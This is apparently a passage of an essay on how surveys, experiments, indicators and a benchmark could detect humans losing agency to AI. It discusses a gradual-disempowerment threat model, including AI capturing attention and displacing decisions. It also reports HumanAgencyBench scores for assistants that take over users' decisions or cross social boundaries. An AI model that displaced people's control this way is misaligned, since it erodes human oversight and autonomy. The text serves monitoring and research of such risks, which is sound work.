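Eudaimonic questions are more closely related to agency than life satisfaction questions are, and in some cases they would probably detect its loss. A clerk whose software overrides her decisions all day would have reason to disagree with the statement "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life". If AI took over most paid work, scores on the question about whether the things people do are worthwhile might also fall, since many people get their sense of purpose from a job.

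The statement about autonomy is worded in terms of what people want, so a man who no longer wants a job, or a vote that counts, can agree with it completely. People may also agree more strongly because of AI. A woman whose AI assistant handles her letters, bookings and tax return has more time for the things she values, so she would be right to give a higher score. But her score would not show whether she could still manage without the assistant.

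A high score on purpose is also limited evidence because people can be wrong about how much their actions matter. The resident who sent the comment about the forest, for example, may well have found that worthwhile. Plant doubts that Aristotle, whose idea of living well gave eudaimonic well-being its name, would have considered someone's belief that her life is meaningful to be much evidence that she is living virtuously.

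These questions therefore answer part of the objection about surveys, because they should detect a loss of personal control that people mind, probably sooner than a general question would. But they are about a person's own life, so someone with a full and purposeful private life can agree with all of them in a country where no citizen has any influence.

### If people went short

Absolute disempowerment would show up in the average, because poverty lowers life satisfaction for years and hunger would surely lower it more. Frijters and colleagues also report that in Australia a financial setback lowers life satisfaction about twice as much as an improvement of the same size raises it. If incomes in the model doubled over 20 years and then fell back to where they began, the average would drop by about another 0.4 points, to nearly 0.6 below its starting level.

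Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, based on economists' simulations, in which AI takes over one task after another. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Life satisfaction might follow the same path and look healthy during the years when people still had enough influence to change course. Kulveit and colleagues expect shortages to arrive gradually and unevenly, perhaps starting with higher prices for goods that need a lot of land or energy, so surveys of household finances could show the strain before life satisfaction fell far.

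By the time the average fell sharply, a government that no longer needed its people's taxes or labour would have less reason to act on the figure or to keep paying for the survey.

Some forms of absolute disempowerment might never show up in well-being surveys. Kulveit and colleagues describe a culture in which AI systems find ever stronger ways to hold people's attention, or enlist them in ideological battles they barely understand. Someone absorbed in such a cause could have a great sense of purpose and rate her life a 9 out of 10. Her loss of agency would not show up as poverty or boredom, and asking how she felt yesterday would not reveal it either.

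## Ways to measure agency directly

Someone who devotes herself to a cause that an AI system chose for her may rate her life a 9, so researchers need another way to measure her agency. They can ask her how much control she feels, find out what she would give up to have more of it, or check who makes the decisions that affect her. How much control people report and what they would give up for more of it can both adapt, just as life satisfaction does. Records of who decides do not depend on anyone's feelings, but few such records exist.

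### Asking people how much control they have

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out, from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal). Few common survey questions come closer to measuring agency. But the question measures only perceived control, so the warehouse supervisor's answers could recover just as her life satisfaction did. The survey also interviews different people in each round, so researchers can't check whether one person's answer fell and then recovered. Gallup's question about freedom has the same problems.

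In 1989 the psychologist Carol Ryff published questionnaires for six parts of eudaimonic well-being. Her autonomy scale measures whether people trust their own opinions and resist pressure to conform. This is closer to personality than to agency, since a stubborn prisoner could score high on it. Her environmental mastery scale is more useful because it measures whether people feel in charge of their living situation. The study Midlife in the United States has given versions of both scales to the same adults several times since the 1990s, so researchers can track changes in individuals. But the mastery scale could still miss a loss of agency, because someone whose assistant runs their affairs smoothly may feel more in charge than before.

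In 2005 the economist Sabina Alkire reviewed psychologists' measures of agency to find ones that could help in research on poverty. Some measure self-direction, or how much people value choosing for themselves. Others measure self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do what a task requires, or self-determination, which depends on whether she acts for her own reasons or because someone makes her. A clerk who follows software all day might value choosing for herself and believe she could do the job unaided, but say she follows the software only because she has to. After ten years she might say she follows it because it works, and her self-determination score would rise.

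Of these measures, self-efficacy is probably the hardest for adaptation to distort, provided the question is about a specific task. Someone can get used to not doing her own tax return, but if a researcher asks whether she still could, she has to think about the forms rather than her mood. Her answer may be wrong, and only trying the task would show whether she is right.

### Asking what people would give up

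Researchers can also ask people to choose between control and other good things. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, described such choices to 2,699 people in the United States. The participants were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, people chose between a job that paid $80,000 and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep and a job that paid $140,000 and left time for 6. The researchers asked which option people would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life.

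People chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. When they didn't, their expectations about other parts of life helped explain their choice. Control over one's life was among the four that mattered most, along with a sense of purpose, family happiness and social status. So people knowingly give up some happiness for control, and a government that looked only at happiness would miss part of what they want. But expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, and all the choices were hypothetical.

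People also chose the better-paid option more often than they expected it to make them happier. Economists who use life satisfaction data to calculate compensation for a loss may therefore overestimate the sum people would choose to accept. If that holds for agency, people might sell their influence for less than the earlier estimates of compensating income suggest.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, developed a more exact method. They asked people to rate 126 aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, including "Your sense of control over your life", and then to choose between small changes from those ratings. Suppose a woman rates her sense of control at 58 and her enjoyment of life at 70. The survey might offer her 4 more points of control or 6 more points of enjoyment. The researchers assume that she chooses control if

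M(control) × 4 > M(enjoyment) × 6

where M is the value she puts on one extra point. If she chooses control, one point of control is worth more than 1.5 points of enjoyment to her. The researchers also allowed for careless answers. Their main estimates use about 574,000 choices by 896 online workers, who were not representative of the United States and had the patience to finish nine rounds of questions.

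These workers cared most about their families, money worries and health. They valued a point of life satisfaction only about twice as much as a point of the average aspect, and a point of their children's health 67 times as much. A group of aspects about trust in other people and institutions came near the bottom, with a point worth about a fifth as much as a point of the average aspect. Trusting the courts is different from having influence over them, but the result suggests that people might place little value on collective influence before they had lost any. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), which reported an earlier survey of about 4,600 Americans, found that people valued their freedoms highly. The two surveys used different methods, but people may also care more about freedoms they can use themselves than about institutions they rarely deal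 with.

The 2025 study is especially useful for detecting adaptation because it measures both how much of something people have and how much they value having more. For many aspects of well-being, people who had less valued an extra point more highly. Benjamin and colleagues attribute such patterns to differences in people's opportunities. If two women want control equally but one has a domineering boss, she will have less control and value an increase more highly. If they have equal opportunities but one cares less about control, she will have less of it and value an increase less.

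The study compared different people, but the same reasoning could apply to one person over time. If software takes away control that she still wants, her rating of her control should fall and the value she puts on another point of it should rise. If she has stopped wanting control, her rating may fall without any rise in the value she puts on another point. A researcher could then tell a loss she still minds from one she has accepted.

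The method measures the value of control only relative to other things, so if she fell ill, health would become more valuable to her and control would seem to matter less. Her ratings could also shift because she used the scale differently, which calibration and memory questions would only partly correct.

Asking people hundreds of such questions every year would be expensive, but a simpler question may be able to replace them. When the researchers asked people how much they would give up to have more of each aspect, the average ratings correlated at 0.93 with the values estimated from choices, so the two methods rank the aspects in nearly the same order. Nobody has shown that the simpler question would detect a change in one person.

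### Paying to keep a decision

Hypothetical choices cost people nothing, so economists have also used real money. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people in a laboratory experiment would pay to make a decision themselves, even when it brought them no other benefit.

Participants worked in pairs. One of them, the principal, had the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. Effort cost money but made success more likely. The principal could also hand this right to the other participant, whose interests were somewhat different. Before finding out what the partner would do, the principal stated the minimum effort the partner would have to put in to make handing over the right worthwhile. At that minimum, keeping the right and handing it over should seem equally good to the principal.

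Both options amount to gambles with known prizes and chances. Later in the experiment, the principals saw the same gambles again, with no decision to make, and said how much certain money each was worth to them. Suppose one principal values the gamble from keeping the decision at £10 and the gamble from handing it over at £12. She treated them as equal when control was at stake, so control must have been worth £2 to her. Her dislike of risk can't explain the difference, because it affects her valuation of both gambles.

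The large majority of participants valued the right to decide for its own sake. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports similar experiments in France and Japan that tested three possible reasons: people might want power over others, independence from others, or self-reliance, meaning a result that depends on themselves. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country.

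If that is the main motive, these experiments measure the value of personal control much better than the value of collective influence. One voter among millions can hardly make an election result depend on her, but she may care a great deal that voters as a group decide it.

Because participants answer in money, changes in how people use a happiness scale can't affect the results, but changes in what they want still can. Someone who has let an assistant manage her savings for ten years might pay nothing to manage them herself, perhaps because she has stopped caring or because she no longer trusts her own judgement. The experiments also measure how much people value making decisions, not how many they get to make, so a person with no control at all could get a high score. They were one-off studies, but researchers could repeat them with the same people every few years.

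### Counting who decides

Some economists argue that governments should report agency separately so that gains elsewhere can't hide its loss. Lima de Miranda and Snower (2020), in *Recoupling Economic and Social Prosperity*, propose four indexes, for solidarity, agency, material gain and environmental sustainability. They compare these to the instruments in an aeroplane, where the right altitude does not make up for a lack of fuel. Part of their theory expresses this as

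V = min(C, βS, γA)

where V is balanced well-being, C is the benefit people get from consumption, S from solidarity and A from agency. Well-being is only as high as the lowest of the three. If β and γ are both 1 and a society has 8 for consumption, 7 for solidarity and 3 for agency, the average is 6, but V is 3. If consumption rises to 12, the average climbs above 7 while V stays at 3.

This assumption about well-being is probably too strict, since Swedish lottery winners became more satisfied with their lives without any change in their political influence. Adaptation could also act through γ, which Lima de Miranda and Snower say depends on culture and history. A society that had come to expect little agency might have a higher γ, and then the same small amount of agency would no longer keep V low.

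One model gives a good reason not to use economic statistics as a substitute for measuring agency. In it, income inequality can rise by the same amount because effort pays better or because luck matters more, but people gain agency in the first case and lose it in the second.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence in the economy, culture and the state. The table lists some of their indicators and a weakness of each.

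| What to count | Weakness | Records over time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of economic output that goes to labour | It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI | Decades of official statistics |
| Share of output that goes to AI, separate from labour and other capital | It could stay small if AI became cheap, however much people relied on it | No standard statistic |
| Share of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make | A manager who approves every recommendation may count as the decision-maker | No standard statistic |
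| Share of widely consumed content that people create | People and AI systems often produce it together | Patchy |
| How many people have relationships with AI systems, and how close these are | It depends on what people will admit | Separate surveys |
| Complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can understand them | Laws also become complex because societies do | Researchers could measure old laws |
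| Whether elections, consultations and other democratic mechanisms still affect what governments do | It requires judgement about causes | Expert ratings, such as V-Dem's, cover part of it |

Indicators such as labour's share of output don't depend on people's mood, but most of them measure how much AI does rather than how much influence people have lost. When an AI system drafts a law, members of parliament keep their influence if they read the draft, change it and sometimes reject it, but not if they pass whatever it drafts. The AI system writes the law in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence.

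The people who define the indicators can also adapt. Once automatic loan approval is normal, a statistician may no longer think of it as a decision that someone used to make, and may leave it out of the count. Indicators tracked over a long period therefore need fixed definitions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* presents its scale of agency from 0 to 1 as a way of thinking, not as a calibrated measure. The scale doesn't specify how influence is distributed, so a society could score 0.5 because everyone had half the influence they should, or because half the people had their full share and the rest had none. The paper also distinguishes how much agency people have from the chance that they will avoid losing it permanently. A country that scores 0.4 today might be very likely to recover, while one that scores 0.8 might be about to give up its last means of changing course. Nobody can collect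 this measure until someone specifies which decisions count and who must be able to challenge them.

### Testing the assistants

Researchers can test whether AI assistants behave in ways that preserve their users' agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models from five developers on six kinds of behaviour. A language model wrote thousands of imaginary user messages, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour, chosen for quality and variety. Another model then marked each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting points for specific faults.

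In one test, a student asks for help understanding a statistical result but doesn't want to be told the explanation. One assistant asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, and it scored 10. Another explained the result and scored 0, losing 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for leaving the student nothing to work out, and more for other faults.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
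|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the user left out | 24% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | Points out a false claim without being asked | 40% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaves a choice such as quitting a job to the user | 39% |
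| Encouraging learning | Helps the user reach an answer without giving it | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Declines to act as the user's partner or professional adviser | 33% |

Scores varied widely between companies and did not improve steadily. Anthropic's models averaged 60% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 18% for xAI's, but scored lowest on respecting unusual values. Some of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. The newest models did much better than most older ones on clarifying questions. Developers could therefore change how far their assistants support users' agency without users noticing, and a fixed test would detect the change.

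The imaginary users don't adapt, which is a great advantage over surveys and the thumbs-up ratings of real users. But the marking depends on judgements about what agency is, and the 468 people who marked 900 of the replies for Sturgeon and colleagues often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the marking model scored 0.58 against the average human mark, while individual people scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. The model was more consistent than individual people, though it may have been consistently wrong.

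Each test is also a single message in English, while people usually lose control over the course of many conversations. A good reply does not guarantee that the user keeps control, because if an assistant refuses to decide whether she should quit her job, she can ask another one. The researchers warn developers not to treat the scores as a target, and they suggest randomised trials to find out how the behaviour being tested affects people. The benchmark is designed to change as models improve, so it is less useful as a record over time unless somebody also keeps running the old tests with the old marking rules.

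### A monitoring design

Each of these measures can miss a loss that another would detect, so it makes sense to use several. A good design would follow the same people over time, ask them factual questions about who makes decisions, and compare their answers with indicators that do not depend on self-reports.

The panel might interview 5,000 people every year, starting before AI systems have taken over most of the decisions it covers, so that researchers have a baseline. It would replace members who left and keep the wording and order of its questions fixed, because Gallup found that changing the order can move the answers considerably. People would rate their life satisfaction first, then how much control they feel they have, and finally how much they would give up for more control.

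The factual questions would cover perhaps ten ordinary decisions, such as how to order tasks at work, where to put savings, what news to read and how to answer a difficult message. People would say whether they, another person or software made each decision the last time it came up. They would also say whether they had tried to change a decision they disliked and whether they succeeded. Adaptation affects these answers less than it affects ratings of control, because a worker who no longer minds the software can still report that it sets her tasks.

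Changes in a count like this are also fairly easy to detect. If 60% of people decided the order of their own tasks in one year and 54% did ten years later, surveying a separate sample of 1,000 people each year would detect the fall about three times out of four. Interviewing the same people both times would usually detect it more often. Survey questions work least well when people don't know who made a decision, as when software rejects a job application. Researchers would need employers' or government records for those cases.

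Researchers could test whether people can take decisions back from their assistants by paying a randomly chosen tenth of the panel each year to go without them for a week. If people could still write their own letters and manage their own budgets, they would have delegated these tasks without losing much agency. If a growing share failed or refused to try each year, people would be losing agency.

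The outside indicators could include the share of output that goes to labour, the share of official decisions that a person reviews and sometimes overturns, and the number of bills that parliament amends before passing them. Researchers could add the scores of popular AI assistants on a fixed set of tests. These indicators would cover some of the collective influence that people can't report on from their own experience.

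The table shows how to read the main patterns.

| Control people feel | Decisions people make themselves | Outside indicators of human influence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls and stays down | Fall | Fall | A loss that people still mind |
| Falls and recovers, or hardly moves | Fall and stay down | Fall | A loss that people have adapted to |
| Steady | Steady | Fall | A loss of collective influence that people have not noticed |
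| Steady or rising | Fall | Steady | Delegation, which the week without assistants can check |
| Falls | Steady | Steady | Low mood, or dislike of the government |

The second row describes the pattern that a well-being survey alone could not detect. A sudden loss of agency would lower people's sense of control for a year or two, but a slow one might hardly lower it, because in the model of fading shocks reported control soon stops falling even if small losses continue. Researchers would therefore look for a steady fall in the number of decisions people make while their sense of control stays nearly level. They would also need to rule out that people were glad to hand over these decisions from the start.

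When people's reported sense of control recovers, measuring how much they would give up to get decisions back helps explain why. If they would give up as much as before, they still want control, and their higher ratings may reflect better moods or a different use of the scale. If they would give up much less, they now want control less. This could be adaptation or a sensible change of mind, because someone who has found that an assistant handles her pension well has a reason to stop wanting to manage it.

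Another experiment could help show whether people are content only because they don't know what they have given up. Researchers could show a random half of the panel a record of the decisions they used to make, who makes them now and what happened when other people tried to take them back. The other half would see nothing. If both halves were equally content to leave things as they were, the informed half would be content despite knowing what they had lost. If many more people in the informed half wanted their decisions back, much of the other half's contentment would have depended on not knowing.
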